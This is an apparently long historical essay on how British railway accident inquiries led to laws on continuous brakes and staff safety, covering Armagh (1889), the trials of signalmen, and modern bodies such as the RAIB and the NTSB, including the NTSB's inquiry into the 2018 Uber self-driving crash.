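The block system and interlocking made it less likely that a driver would meet another train on his line, but a driver who did meet one still had to stop. In September 1858 the Board of Trade told the companies that most trains had too little brake power to prevent accidents. In the early 1870s many expresses still had no continuous brake.

### Shipton-on-Cherwell and the Newark trials

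On Christmas Eve 1874 a Great Western train was running at about 40 miles an hour near Shipton-on-Cherwell, north of Oxford, when a metal tyre broke on a wheel of the carriage behind the engines. The carriage left the rails but stayed upright for about 300 yards. A passenger waved to the fireman, and the driver braked and whistled for the guard at the back, who did not hear. The engines slowed, but the unbraked carriages kept pushing from behind. They crushed the damaged carriage and ran down an embankment, and some fell into a canal. Thirty-four people died.

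Captain Tyler wrote that the train could have stopped without casualties if it had had continuous brakes along its whole length. Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter from an 1879 American book, treats his remark as the start of a long public dispute. The Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, appointed in 1874, asked guards and drivers how far their trains ran before stopping. Their answers were mostly guesses, so in 1875 the commission arranged brake trials near Newark in Nottinghamshire.

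Two engineers supervised the trials, with help from officers and men of the Royal Engineers. Each competing brake had its own train of an engine and thirteen carriages, and the trains made about seventy runs over six working days. Catskill Archive counts eight brakes, while Railway Wonders of the World counts nine trains. Some brakes used compressed air or a vacuum, and others steam or water. Three were American, including George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, which performed best.

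The first runs used only hand brakes. Trains travelling at an average of 47 miles an hour took 1,120 yards to stop, almost two-thirds of a mile. In a letter that an MP later read to the Commons, the engineer Thomas Harrison, a member of the Commission, wrote that railway officials "were not prepared for this result".

The Commission concluded from the best runs that a train on level track should be able to stop from 50 miles an hour in 275 yards. For other speeds it scaled the distance by the square of the speed, because a train going twice as fast has four times the energy for the brakes to absorb.

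| Speed (miles an hour) | Stopping distance (yards) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100 |
| 40 | 180 |
| 50 | 275 |
| 60 | 400 |

By the same rule, a train doing 47 miles an hour should stop in about 243 yards, so the hand-braked trains had needed more than four times that distance. In 1877 the Commission recommended that the law require every train to carry enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances. The larger figure allowed for wet rails, bad weather and steep hills.

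### What happens when a train divides

Good stopping distances did not settle which continuous brake was safest, because the leading designs behaved in opposite ways when a coupling broke.

In a simple vacuum brake, a pipe runs the length of the train and connects to a cylinder under each carriage. To stop, the driver uses a device on the engine to suck air out of the pipe. Outside air pressure then moves a piston in each cylinder, which presses blocks against the wheels. To release the brakes, he lets air back into the pipe. If the train divides, air enters the broken pipe and every brake comes off. The rear carriages have no engine to put their brakes on again, and the driver cannot brake the front ones until someone closes the open end of the pipe.

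In an automatic vacuum brake, by contrast, the engine keeps a vacuum in the pipe while the train is running, and this holds the brakes off. When the driver lets air into the pipe, it pushes on one side of each piston while a valve keeps the vacuum on the other side, which presses the brake blocks against the wheels. If a coupling breaks, air enters through the torn pipe and applies the brakes without any action by the driver.

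Westinghouse's version used compressed air. A pump on the engine filled the pipe and a small tank under every carriage. When the pressure in the pipe fell, a valve on each carriage let air from the tank into the brake cylinder. Because each carriage carried its own air supply, both halves of a divided train would stop. The Great Northern had applied the same principle to its signals after Abbots Ripton.

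Some railwaymen distrusted any brake that could apply itself. Richard Moon, chairman of the London and North Western, said nobody in his senses would risk a train with one. John Hick, one of his directors, told the Commons that he would rather rely on a careful man than on automatic machinery, which might contain a hidden flaw. Another MP pointed out in the same debate that Westinghouse brakes did sometimes fail.

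An 1879 chapter reproduced by Catskill Archive contains a good answer to Hick. Crews learn to trust a simple brake that works ninety-nine times in a hundred, and most of its failures happen to do no harm. Sooner or later, it will fail when a train is in danger. The chapter predicted that non-automatic brakes would remain in use until they caused an unforgettable catastrophe.

### The battle of the brakes

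On 30 August 1877 the Board sent the companies a circular with its own definition of a good continuous brake:

- it should stop trains efficiently, act instantaneously and be easy for drivers or guards to apply;
- in an accident, it should apply itself instantaneously;
- the crew should be able to put it on and take it off easily on the engine and every vehicle;
- the company should use it regularly in daily working;
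- its materials should be durable and easy to maintain.

The fourth condition ruled out brakes kept only for emergencies, because they might be broken when a driver needed them. The Board also threatened that if the companies did not make an effort, they would bring on themselves interference that nobody wanted.

Westinghouse's automatic brake met all five conditions, and at most one other brake did. Westinghouse's main rival, Smith's simple vacuum brake, was neither automatic nor instantaneous, and its materials wore out. But it was cheap to buy and easy to understand, and by 1879 British railways used it about twice as much as Westinghouse's.

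The London and North Western, which carried about a tenth of the country's passengers, used neither. Its locomotive superintendent, Francis Webb, had co-invented and partly owned a brake that the Board said nobody could reasonably call continuous. After an accident near Warrington, the Board told the company that if an efficient brake could have prevented the next accident, "a heavy personal responsibility" would rest on those who had neglected it. The company replied politely but kept fitting Webb's brake. By June 1879 it had fitted the brake to 2,052 carriages, more than any other company had equipped with any one type of brake.

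In an accident on the same railway in 1877, a driver had 1,500 yards' warning of a 30-yard gap in the rails and still ran into it at six miles an hour. According to Hansard, Arthur Peel, a former Board of Trade minister, told the Commons that people who examined the train immediately afterwards found some tyres hot, some lukewarm and some cold. The four men in charge of the brakes had put them on at four different times.

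Tyler, like Webb, had a financial interest. After he retired as chief inspecting officer, Westinghouse invited him to join the company that owned the automatic brake. Tyler disclosed the offer at the end of a public lecture on brakes, and an audience member called the lecture "an elaborate puff". Tyler had recommended automatic action in 1874, before the offer, and the Newark results did not depend on his word. But his move gave opponents an easy way to dismiss the inspectors' advice.

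A bad choice by one company also affected its neighbours. Carriages often travelled over several companies' lines, and if their brakes did not match the engine's, the crew had to go back to hand brakes. The Midland alone used six types of brake. Each company could therefore gain by waiting to see what the others chose, and the Board would not choose for them.

### Returns instead of orders

In 1878 Parliament required the railway companies to report every six months how many of their engines and carriages had continuous brakes, and of what type. In the six months to the end of December, the companies fitted them to 127 more engines, out of about 4,000, and to about 1,200 more carriages, out of about 32,000. At that pace, fitting every carriage would have taken until about 1889, and many of the newly fitted brakes failed the Board's conditions.

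In 1879 Baxter, the MP for Montrose, asked for a law with a fixed deadline. He said the inspectors had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, and that efficient brakes might have prevented or lessened 952 of them. Hansard records several objections from the companies' representatives. Colonel Makins complained that his company could not get delivery of an automatic brake it had ordered, and warned that compulsion would let the patent owners double their prices.

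Makins put the cost for his railway at £75,000 to £80,000, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year for maintenance. Peel had read that a brake cost £100 for an engine and £35 for a carriage. At Peel's prices, equipping the 3,200 or so engines and 22,000 carriages that had no continuous brake would have cost about £1.1 million. Interest at 5% and maintenance in the proportion Makins gave would have cost about £130,000 a year.

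Around 1870 the companies were paying about £470,000 a year in compensation for injured passengers and damaged goods. On these rough figures, brakes would have paid for themselves by preventing a little over a quarter of that. This break-even point is much easier to reach than the block system's on the Great Northern. The estimate leaves out the cost of replacing existing brakes that did not meet the Board's conditions. Even so, uncertainty over which brake to choose explains the delay better than expense does.

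Tennant, a railway director, raised a more awkward objection, based on an 1868 Act that had required a means of communication between passengers and train crews in a form the Board approved. The Board approved one design, the companies installed it, and the Board then withdrew its approval, which left the Act with no practical effect. Tennant also pointed out that no brake could be "instantaneously self-acting" in every accident, since a broken axle might leave the brake pipe untouched.

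Lord Sandon, the President of the Board, refused to go beyond the returns. He said that publicity had already spread interlocking and the block system, and that an Act might preserve a brake that would be out of date by 1890. Like the select committee of 1873, he feared that companies would treat a legal minimum, such as a stop within 500 yards, as enough. He also feared that large numbers of government inspectors would end up checking equipment.

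The publicity had some effect. At the end of 1878, only about a fifth of carriages in the United Kingdom had any continuous brake. By June 1889, 82% of English passenger vehicles had one, including 60% with an automatic type. But in Scotland 40% still had none, and in all of Ireland only one engine and six vehicles had an automatic brake.

### The excursion from Armagh

The Great Northern Railway of Ireland, a separate company from the English Great Northern, had been warned about its brakes. In 1878 one of its trains came apart and the two portions collided. Charles Hutchinson, the inspector who had passed the Tay Bridge that year, told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented the collision. Its secretary replied that the simple vacuum brake was only on trial, but the company was still using it in 1889.

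On 12 June 1889 about 940 people, most of them children, boarded a Sunday school excursion from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) reproduces the railwaymen's evidence and Hutchinson's report. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had never driven a train on that line. His instructions were to take thirteen vehicles, and he objected when he found there would be fifteen. By his account, the stationmaster told him other drivers did not grumble about excursions.

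James Elliott, a senior clerk in charge of the excursion, suggested that the engine of the 10.35 ordinary train should push from behind. The stationmaster arranged this, but McGrath then said he could manage without the help, and they cancelled it. The excursion left at 10.15 and climbed for about three miles, first at 1 in 82 and then at 1 in 75. At 10.33 it stalled about 200 yards from the top.

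Elliott decided to take the first five vehicles to a siding at the next station and come back for the other ten. William Moorhead, the assistant guard, disconnected the brake pipe behind the fifth vehicle. This left the rear ten without the vacuum brake, held on the hill only by the hand brake in the last van and some stones behind the wheels. Moorhead wedged a small stone behind a wheel of the sixth vehicle and unscrewed the coupling, and both portions stood still.

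McGrath then let his engine drop back a foot or so to get a start. The bump pushed the sixth vehicle over its stone. It and the eight behind it rolled against the last van, which crushed the stones behind its wheels and began to move. Thomas Henry, the guard, had been on the ground laying stones. He climbed back in, but even with two passengers helping, he could not tighten the brake any further. Moorhead ran after the carriages to recouple them, but he fell twice and never caught them.

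The ordinary train had left Armagh at about 10.39. The line was a single track. The company had a system to prevent trains from meeting head-on, but it separated trains going the same way only by time. A passenger train had to wait ten minutes before following another, and this one had waited more than twenty. Nobody at Armagh knew that the excursion had stalled.

Patrick Murphy, driving the ordinary train, slowed from about 25 miles an hour to 5 before the runaway carriages hit his engine. The carriages had rolled a mile and a half and dropped about 106 feet. McGrath thought they had not gone faster than 30 miles an hour until near the end, and Hutchinson estimated about 40 at the collision. Hutchinson's estimate is plausible, because the drop was enough for 56 miles an hour if nothing had slowed them. The collision wrecked the last three vehicles on top of a 46-foot embankment.

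The collision also broke the ordinary train in two, which made its simple vacuum brake useless. Both portions began rolling back towards Armagh. Murphy stopped one with the hand brake on the engine's coal tender, and the guard stopped the other with his own.

### Counting the dead

Hutchinson's report, dated 8 July, gives 78 deaths "up to the present time" and 260 injured. It lists the dead by name, and 22 of them were aged 15 or under. *The story of HMRI* (2022), a history by today's rail regulator, ORR, gives 80 killed and 260 injured. Most likely, two more people died of their injuries after Hutchinson finished his report.

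The Spectator (1989) reprinted its report of 15 June 1889, which also gives 80 dead but only 60 seriously injured. The report appeared three days after the collision, so its death toll probably matches the later one by chance. Its smaller injury figure counts only serious cases, whereas Hutchinson's included people "more or less seriously injured".

### What Hutchinson found

Hutchinson tested both stages of the accident on 22 June. He used the same engine, the twelve surviving vehicles and three similar ones, loaded to match the weight of the passengers. With an experienced driver, the train climbed the hill at a steady 15 miles an hour. He concluded that McGrath had managed the engine badly. But he did not discuss whether the vacuum brake had dragged on the wheels during the climb, a fault that had slowed one of the trains at Newark.

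He then divided the test train and had the engine bump the rear portion. The brake in the last van held all ten vehicles with no stones behind its wheels. This is plausible given the weights in his report. The ten vehicles weighed about 125 tonnes, so on a slope of 1 in 75 gravity pulled them downhill with a force of about 1.7 tonnes, which the 11-tonne van could hold with its brake fully on.

The collision had destroyed the original van, so the experiment could not show whether that van's brake was on. Two carriage examiners said it had worked that morning. Hutchinson thought that either Henry had not applied it properly or a passenger had turned the handle while Henry was outside, and he gave Henry the benefit of the doubt.

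Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible, for not testing the hand brake by letting the train settle against it and for not leaving Henry beside it. He calculated that the plan would not have saved time, because the ordinary train could have pushed the excursion over the top just as soon. He also criticised the choice of engine and driver, the locked carriage doors and the decision to allow passengers into the brake vans.

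He spent far more of the report criticising individuals than discussing equipment, but he was clear that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The rear carriages would have stayed where they were, whatever Elliott or Henry did. He made a smaller claim for the block system. It would have kept the ordinary train at Armagh, where the runaway carriages would have arrived more slowly and hit a standing engine or run into a goods yard.

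### From the collision to the Act

Hansard records that six days after the collision, an MP asked Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the President of the Board, to proceed at once with legislation he had already promised. Hicks Beach told Parliament that he would introduce a bill requiring automatic brakes if Hutchinson found that they would have prevented the accident. Within four weeks, Hutchinson reported that they would have.

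On 15 July, according to Hansard, Hicks Beach confirmed that the Armagh company worked only 23 of its 518 miles by the block system. None of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements. The Board also advised companies to put a guard with a brake at the back of every train, but could not enforce even that.

The government had little parliamentary time left and had promised not to introduce anything controversial. Its first bill covered the block system, safer couplings between wagons, and bridges to replace dangerous level crossings. Hicks Beach told the Commons on 23 July, according to Hansard, that he had found "very large and persistent opposition" to it. Two days later MPs pressed him to find time for the bill, and one mentioned a memorial that the labour members had signed.

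A narrower bill had its second reading in the Commons on 2 August. It kept the three safeguards that inspectors had been recommending for decades. Sir John Brunner objected that officials should not decide the exact form of railway equipment. Hansard records that in the Lords on 22 August, the minister in charge called the brake provision probably the most important. The bill became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision.

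Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*, a page by a railway heritage group, quotes the beginning of section 1, which let the Board order any company to adopt the block system on its passenger lines, interlock its points and signals, and use continuous brakes on all passenger trains. Each order set its own deadline and could allow exceptions. The Act also let companies borrow to pay for the work.

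The 1889 Act's conditions for brakes closely followed the circular of 1877. The brake had to act instantaneously, work on every vehicle and be in regular daily use. The circular had asked for a brake that applied itself "in case of accident", but the Act required one that applied itself if the connection along the train failed, which removed Tennant's objection about broken axles. The Act did not name a patent, so a company could choose compressed air or an automatic vacuum brake, and a better design could replace either. This avoided the danger that worried Sandon and Brunner, but it did not make different companies' brakes compatible.

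### How the Board used its new power

The Board took time to issue its orders. In August 1890, fourteen months after the collision, an MP asked whether the Armagh company had received one. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach replied that the company had promised to fit suitable brakes to all its passenger trains and that the Board would shortly make an order to that effect. In this case the Board obtained the company's agreement first and then used the order to make it binding.

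The change from simple to automatic brakes brought a new risk. By March 1890 even Moon's company, the London and North Western, was using automatic brakes. On 4 March one of its expresses ran away down the long descent towards Carlisle and hit a standing engine, killing four people. The train had automatic vacuum brakes, but its engine could also work simple ones, and the driver had confused the two.

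The historian Jack Simmons wrote that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking ceased in Britain once the companies had complied with the 1889 Act. In the early 1870s, inspectors were finding some 136 accidents a year that better brakes might have prevented or lessened. Continuous brakes cannot account for all of the improvement, because the Act also extended the block system and interlocking, which prevented many of the emergencies in which a driver would have needed his brakes.

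### Why Armagh led to a law

Shipton had killed 34 people and led to brake trials. In 1877 the Royal Commission recommended compulsory brake requirements, but the government did not act. The scale of the Armagh disaster and the number of children among the victims made further delay politically difficult. Public pressure was especially important because Parliament passed the Act before most people could read Hutchinson's findings. The Board kept his report private while criminal charges were pending, and Sinton Family Trees notes that printed copies reached the company only on 7 November.

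Similar pressure in January 1875 could not have produced the same Act, because nobody had yet compared the brakes under controlled conditions. By 1889 the Board had trial results, a written definition that companies had known about for twelve years, and returns showing which companies were behind. Most English passenger vehicles already had automatic brakes, so companies could hardly call them impractical, and those that had paid for them had less reason to oppose the bill.

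The inspectors' preparation made a quick law possible, but most of that work was done long before Armagh. In 1879 Baxter asked for continuous brakes to be made compulsory, based on conditions very similar to those Parliament adopted ten years later. The companies had some reason to ask for time then, since makers could not supply enough brakes and the early ones were unreliable. A deadline of five or six years would have allowed for both problems, and the Armagh train would then almost certainly have had an automatic brake.

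Even after the disaster, the first bill did not have enough support in Parliament to pass in full, so the government dropped the provision for safer couplings to save the rest. Safer couplings would have protected railwaymen who had to step between wagons to join or separate them.

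## Railway workers as casualties and as defendants

The safer couplings that the government dropped from its bill in 1889 would have protected railway workers, the people whom the railways hurt most. Accidents in 1899 killed 582 workers and injured 15,584, according to Board of Trade figures cited in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006). The number killed was seven times the death toll at Armagh. But workers mostly died one or two at a time, among moving wagons or on the track, and the national newspapers seldom reported these deaths.

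The British Newspaper Archive's *Railway Accidents* reports that by 1900 nine workers were hurt for every passenger. If the same ratio held in 1899, the 16,166 staff casualties that year would correspond to about 1,800 passenger casualties.

Later staff totals are higher still. Railway Work, Life & Death's *Revealing the working lives and accidents of British & Irish railway staff* (2018) puts the number killed or injured in 1911 at more than 28,000. The National Railway Museum counts nearly 30,000 in 1913, including more than 460 deaths. The work had probably not become twice as dangerous, since the official definition of an accident changed in 1895 and 1906, and each time companies had to count injuries they had previously left out. Deaths, which are harder to leave out, fell by about a fifth between 1899 and 1913.

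### Why so few inquiries

Some companies sent the Board none of the injury reports the 1840 Act required. Esbester writes that the others appear to have thought the duty covered only passengers. The UK Parliament ruled out that reading in 1871, when it required notice of any accident that killed or injured "any person whomsoever". But the 1871 Act still let the Board choose which accidents to investigate, and the Board's few inspecting officers spent their time on train accidents.

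Esbester attributes the neglect to the companies' skill at keeping the government out. They had many allies in Parliament, and when a bill threatened them, they promised to make the improvement voluntarily. They refused to recognise trade unions, which might have campaigned about safety. The courts generally held that a worker accepted the risks of his job, including his colleagues' mistakes, so the company usually paid no damages for his death.

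In 1877 drivers, guards, shunters and track workers sent a petition to the Royal Commission on Railway Accidents, objecting that companies habitually classified casualties as the employee's own fault. They suggested other causes, such as excessive hours and too few staff.

The companies' position weakened after about 1890, as they lost representatives in Parliament and labour gained them. The unions could not bargain with the companies directly, so they took their case to MPs and the Board. Even so, when MPs sympathetic to the unions promoted an Act on railwaymen's hours in 1893, they presented it as a passenger safety measure.

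An 1897 law made compensation for injured workers automatic. In 1898, the last full year before it took effect, the Great Western Railway paid employees and injured passengers a total of less than £8,600. In 1913 it paid just under £32,000 to employees and just over £5,100 to injured passengers.

### Two sub-inspectors

In the 1890s the Board appointed two sub-inspectors to look into accidents to staff. The British Safety Council dates the first appointments to 1892, and Esbester puts them between 1893 and 1898. They were at work by March 1895, when Hansard records an MP asking what they had done so far. The President of the Board, James Bryce, replied that moving vehicles had killed 148 railway workers since the sub-inspectors started, not counting train accidents. The sub-inspectors had gone to the scene in 12 of those cases.

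Bryce explained that the law already provided for an inquest. The Board held its own inquiry only if the coroner's return showed exceptional circumstances. For ordinary deaths it therefore relied on inquests, which Colonel Yolland had thought very bad at finding causes. The test was also poorly suited to prevention. A man crushed in the same way as dozens of others was not an exceptional case, but changes in equipment or working methods were most likely to prevent deaths like his.

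The number of inquiries grew, and reports survive on about 21,000 staff accidents between 1900 and 1939. That is an average of a little over 500 a year, whereas casualties in 1911 exceeded 28,000. About a fifth of the investigated accidents were fatal, according to Railway Work, Life & Death, and in most cases the company or inspector held the person who was hurt responsible.

In their statistics for those four decades, the companies attributed more than 95% of casualties to employees' "carelessness", while the state's investigators put the share at about 90%. Esbester quotes a 1927 report on Miller, a track worker run down by a train. The sub-inspector blamed Miller for not keeping a good lookout and for starting work apart from his colleague in a place where danger was likely. He did not ask why the railway had men working there while trains were running.

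Yolland had asked that kind of question at Brockley Whins, and some later reports also looked beyond the injured man. After a worker named French was hurt in 1913, the inspector criticised the foreman for not taking enough care of his men, though a foreman ranked far below the directors.

### The Act of 1900

A Royal Commission examined staff accidents in 1899. Sir Francis Marindin, one of the Board's inspecting officers, told it that giving the Board more powers would take responsibility away from the companies, which ought to bear it. Captain Tyler had said much the same about interlocking a generation earlier. Amos Ford, a sub-inspector, had a lower opinion of the companies: "Some companies think they know best, and do not want any teaching."

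The companies objected strongly to the first bill and got Parliament to revise it heavily. The *Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act 1900* still gave the Board its first power to make binding rules for the safety of staff. A schedule listed twelve subjects, including brake levers on both sides of wagons, lighting where men shunted after dark, and protection for men repairing the track. The Board could also make rules about other avoidable dangers, but only after giving the company a reasonable chance to deal with them itself. Rules could require or ban particular appliances.

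Before making a rule, the Board had to publish a draft and allow at least a month for objections. An objector who was not satisfied with the Board's answer could require the Board to refer the matter to the Railway and Canal Commissioners, a separate body. If the Commissioners found the objection reasonable, the Board could not make the rule. Both the Board and the Commissioners had to consider whether the rule would materially interfere with the country's trade or a railway's necessary operations. A company that broke a rule faced a fine, and up to £10 a day if it continued after conviction.

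The Board made rules in 1902 and 1911, but the process could be slow. Brake levers, for example, were the first item in the 1900 schedule, and the companies argued over the form of the change until 1911. That year's rules gave owners of more than 20,000 vehicles up to twenty years to comply. Companies kept winning extensions until the government suspended the rules at the outbreak of war in 1939.

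In 1906 the Board set up a committee of officials, companies and unions to test safety appliances. After six meetings, the committee decided that fitting automatic couplings to existing wagons was impracticable. The difficulty was real, because collieries owned large fleets of wagons, the railway companies could not force them to pay, and the change was thought worthwhile only if everyone made it. Esbester suspects that the companies also steered the committee away from anything expensive, though he admits that this is hard to prove.

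A power to compel companies did not by itself produce quick results. The 1889 Act worked faster than the Act of 1900, but it covered safeguards that most companies had already largely installed. The 1900 Act covered equipment that companies had barely begun to change, and it let them contest each rule.

In 1913 the railway companies started a "Safety Movement", which used articles and photographs to teach workers safe and unsafe ways to do a job. It needed no costly equipment and left working methods as they were. A government committee began considering further legislation in May 1914, but the war ended its work before it could report. By 1922 the Ministry of Transport, which had taken over from the Board of Trade, was telling the public that only educating the men in "personal carefulness" could reduce casualties.

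One union claimed that company officials secretly controlled the Board's railway department. Esbester thinks the evidence for this is dubious, but he finds that the Board's officials and railway managers had similar ideas about what was reasonable. Sir Arthur Yorke, for example, retired as chief inspecting officer in 1913 and became a director of the Great Western the next year.

### James Holmes at Manor House

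Workers also faced criminal charges. John Rowson, the Walton Junction signalman, was charged with manslaughter in 1867. The best-known such case came in 1892, after the block system had become compulsory.

James Holmes worked nights in the Manor House signal box, near Thirsk in Yorkshire. On 1 November 1892 he came home from his shift to find his baby daughter ill. He slept until his wife woke him because the child was worse. He walked four and a half miles to the doctor's house and back, then learned that she had died. He then walked to the station to telegraph for his mother and report that he was unfit to work that night. The company found no relief for him, and he started his shift at 8 p.m. By then he had slept for three or four hours and walked about 15 miles.

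At about 3.45 a.m. Holmes fell asleep with a goods train standing at his signals. A few minutes later the bell from Otterington, the next box, woke him with a request to send an express. He had forgotten the goods train and accepted the express. It ran into the goods train, and ten people died.

*Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development* traces Holmes's case using the official report and *The Times*. A coroner's jury found him responsible for manslaughter on 18 November. He stood trial on 5 December, 33 days after the collision, and the jury convicted him of killing the goods train's guard. The public had great sympathy for him, and even the prosecutor did not want to press the charge unduly. The judge released him on a promise to return for sentence if called or forfeit £50, and the court applauded.

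People outside the court did question the company's role. The New Zealand Herald's *THE THIRSK RAILWAY CATASTROPHE*, printed three days after the collision, reported that railway officials did not deny that Holmes had asked for relief. It also quoted the *Chronicle*'s view that those who had refused him should stand trial for manslaughter. The court case, however, depended on whether Holmes had been negligent in forgetting a train. His exhaustion and grief lightened his sentence but were not a defence, and nobody at the trial raised the lack of any mechanism to stop him accepting a second train.

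Major Marindin investigated for the Board. His report is dated 9 December, four days after the conviction, so the jury could not have read it. He faulted the company's provision of relief signalmen, which in that district was 17 men to cover 283 regular signalmen. He also faulted a rule that let a signalman offer a second train to the next box before he knew that the first had cleared the section. Without that rule, the signalman at Otterington should not have been offering the express while the goods train was still at Manor House.

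Hansard records that by February 1893 the company's directors had approved 18 more relief signalmen, on top of 52 across the railway. The company said it could not properly change the signalling rule alone, because the other large companies had identical regulations, and that their superintendents would discuss it in March. As at Brockley Whins, the inspector got a fairly prompt response to a recommendation that one company could carry out by itself. The conviction at the trial had given the company no reason to employ more men.

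A century later, prosecutors could charge the company as well. After a 1997 collision at Southall in west London, they charged both the driver and Great Western Trains. The judge did not allow the corporate manslaughter charges to proceed, but the company pleaded guilty to health and safety offences, and the prosecution dropped its case against the driver.

### What a witness risked

The 1871 Act required a railwayman to answer an inspector's questions but did not prevent his answers from being used in court. He could refuse only if he proved a "reasonable excuse", which the Act did not define, so a man who feared prosecution had to guess whether that fear would count as one.

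The essay on signalling and internet law cites only one source for the later practice of keeping such answers out of court, an inspector's report on a level-crossing collision at Brunton Lane in 1983. The protection therefore can't be securely dated any earlier than 1983, and there is no good evidence that Holmes or Rowson had it. The Board did keep its Armagh report private during criminal proceedings in 1889, but that decision applied only to that case.

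In 1913 a train driven by a man named Caudle ran into another at Aisgill, on the line to Carlisle. *FOUND GUILTY*, a newspaper report from that October, describes how he gave the Board's inquiry a clear account and the inspector complimented him on it twice. At his trial for manslaughter he again admitted neglecting the signals, then broke down and wept. The jury convicted him but strongly recommended mercy. He had repeated his admission in court, so the conviction does not prove that the prosecution used what he had told the inspector. But other drivers could see that he had spoken openly and was still convicted. Jimmy Thomas, a leader of the railwaymen's union, argued that the Midland Railway's policies, rather than the driver, had caused the collision.

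Two years later a collision at Quintinshill, near Gretna, killed about 226 people, many of them soldiers. One of two signalmen in the box had signalled to the next box that the line was clear, without warning that a local train was standing on it. Both men denied sending the message. Each had an obvious reason not to admit to it, and both went to prison for manslaughter.

The rules about which events count determine which causes an investigator can find. The Board studied collisions closely for fifty years but learned very little about shunting. People who fear punishment may not talk, so whistleblower protection in AI bills matters to investigators as well as employees.

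## Modern investigators who can only recommend

Britain kept accident investigation inside the railway inspectorate until 2005. By the 1990s the inspectorate belonged to the Health and Safety Executive, which also approved track layouts and signalling schemes. If a layout it had approved contributed to a crash, the Executive would be investigating itself, as the Board of Trade had done after the Tay Bridge fell. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove in west London killed 31 people in 1999, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a separate body like those that already investigated air and marine accidents. Parliament created one in 2003.

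The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which opened on 17 October 2005 and has a staff of about 40, investigates accidents without assigning blame. It cannot enforce safety law, prosecute anyone or order a railway to change anything, but its inspectors can enter railway property, take evidence away, and require people to answer questions and produce records. The branch does not give witness statements to the police unless a court orders it to, a protection that Victorian signalmen could not count on.

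The RAIB must investigate a collision or derailment that kills someone, seriously injures five people or does extensive damage. It may also investigate near misses. It works much more slowly than the inspecting officers did. Captain Rich reported on Staplehurst in 12 days, whereas the RAIB's report on a collision at Salisbury in October 2021 came out in 2023.

The RAIB normally addresses a recommendation to ORR, the rail regulator, even when a company would have to do the work. ORR must make sure the company considers it, then tell the RAIB what the company has done or why it has done nothing. The RAIB publishes the status of each recommendation. A company can still decline, but it must explain why to a regulator that can enforce safety law. After Captain Tyler's report on Walton Junction in 1862, nobody had a duty to ask the company why it had not changed the junction.

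### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), established in 1967, investigates accidents in the air and on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can subpoena documents and testimony, and its investigators can enter and inspect property connected with an accident. Its investigations do not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil suit for damages. This protection is wider than the one Britain gave companies' accident returns in 1842.

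The Secretary of Transportation, whose department contains the main transport regulators, must answer each NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days. States and private companies have no such duty. The NTSB grades the replies as acceptable or unacceptable and publishes the grades. For years it has reported that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. That figure has the same weakness as the Victorian interlocking percentages, because it counts rewording a manual the same as installing a new device in every aircraft.

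On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. By September 2026 it had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 replies as unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*).

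The main disagreement was over a receiver called ADS-B In. Many aircraft must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In picks up those broadcasts, shows nearby traffic to the pilot and can sound a warning. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that the NTSB wants ADS-B In to be compulsory wherever ADS-B Out is. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said it could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter crew 48 seconds before. The FAA did not say whether it would write such a rule.

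The NTSB calls a reply unacceptable if the agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long, so the 11 replies may not all have been refusals. The FAA also may not have carried out all of the other 22 recommendations, since the NTSB can accept a reply while the work is still unfinished. The FAA had already done some of what the NTSB wanted. It had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six more, and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart.

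Unlike the Victorian inspectors, the NTSB was addressing a regulator that could order the change. But the NTSB had blamed that regulator, the FAA, for letting helicopters fly so close to the airport and for failing to act on earlier recommendations to move them. The FAA's head told Shepardson in July that the agency could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The Senate had unanimously passed one bill, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House under fast-track rules. The House had passed a different bill by 396 votes to 10. Neither was law by mid-September, more than nineteen months after the collision, whereas Parliament had legislated within 79 days of the Armagh accident.

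### What the NTSB found in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is an early example of an independent investigation into a system that relied on software to recognise its surroundings.

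Uber gave the investigators a full set of data from the car's 39 minutes on public roads, including video of the operator, and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The investigators examined the car, interviewed staff and obtained training and disciplinary records. They were present when police re-created the scene at night with an officer standing in for the pedestrian. The officer driving could see the stand-in from 637 feet away.

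The data let them reconstruct how the software had classified the pedestrian, almost moment by moment.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
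| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The software instead used a default prediction for the new classification, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was that it would travel along that lane. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

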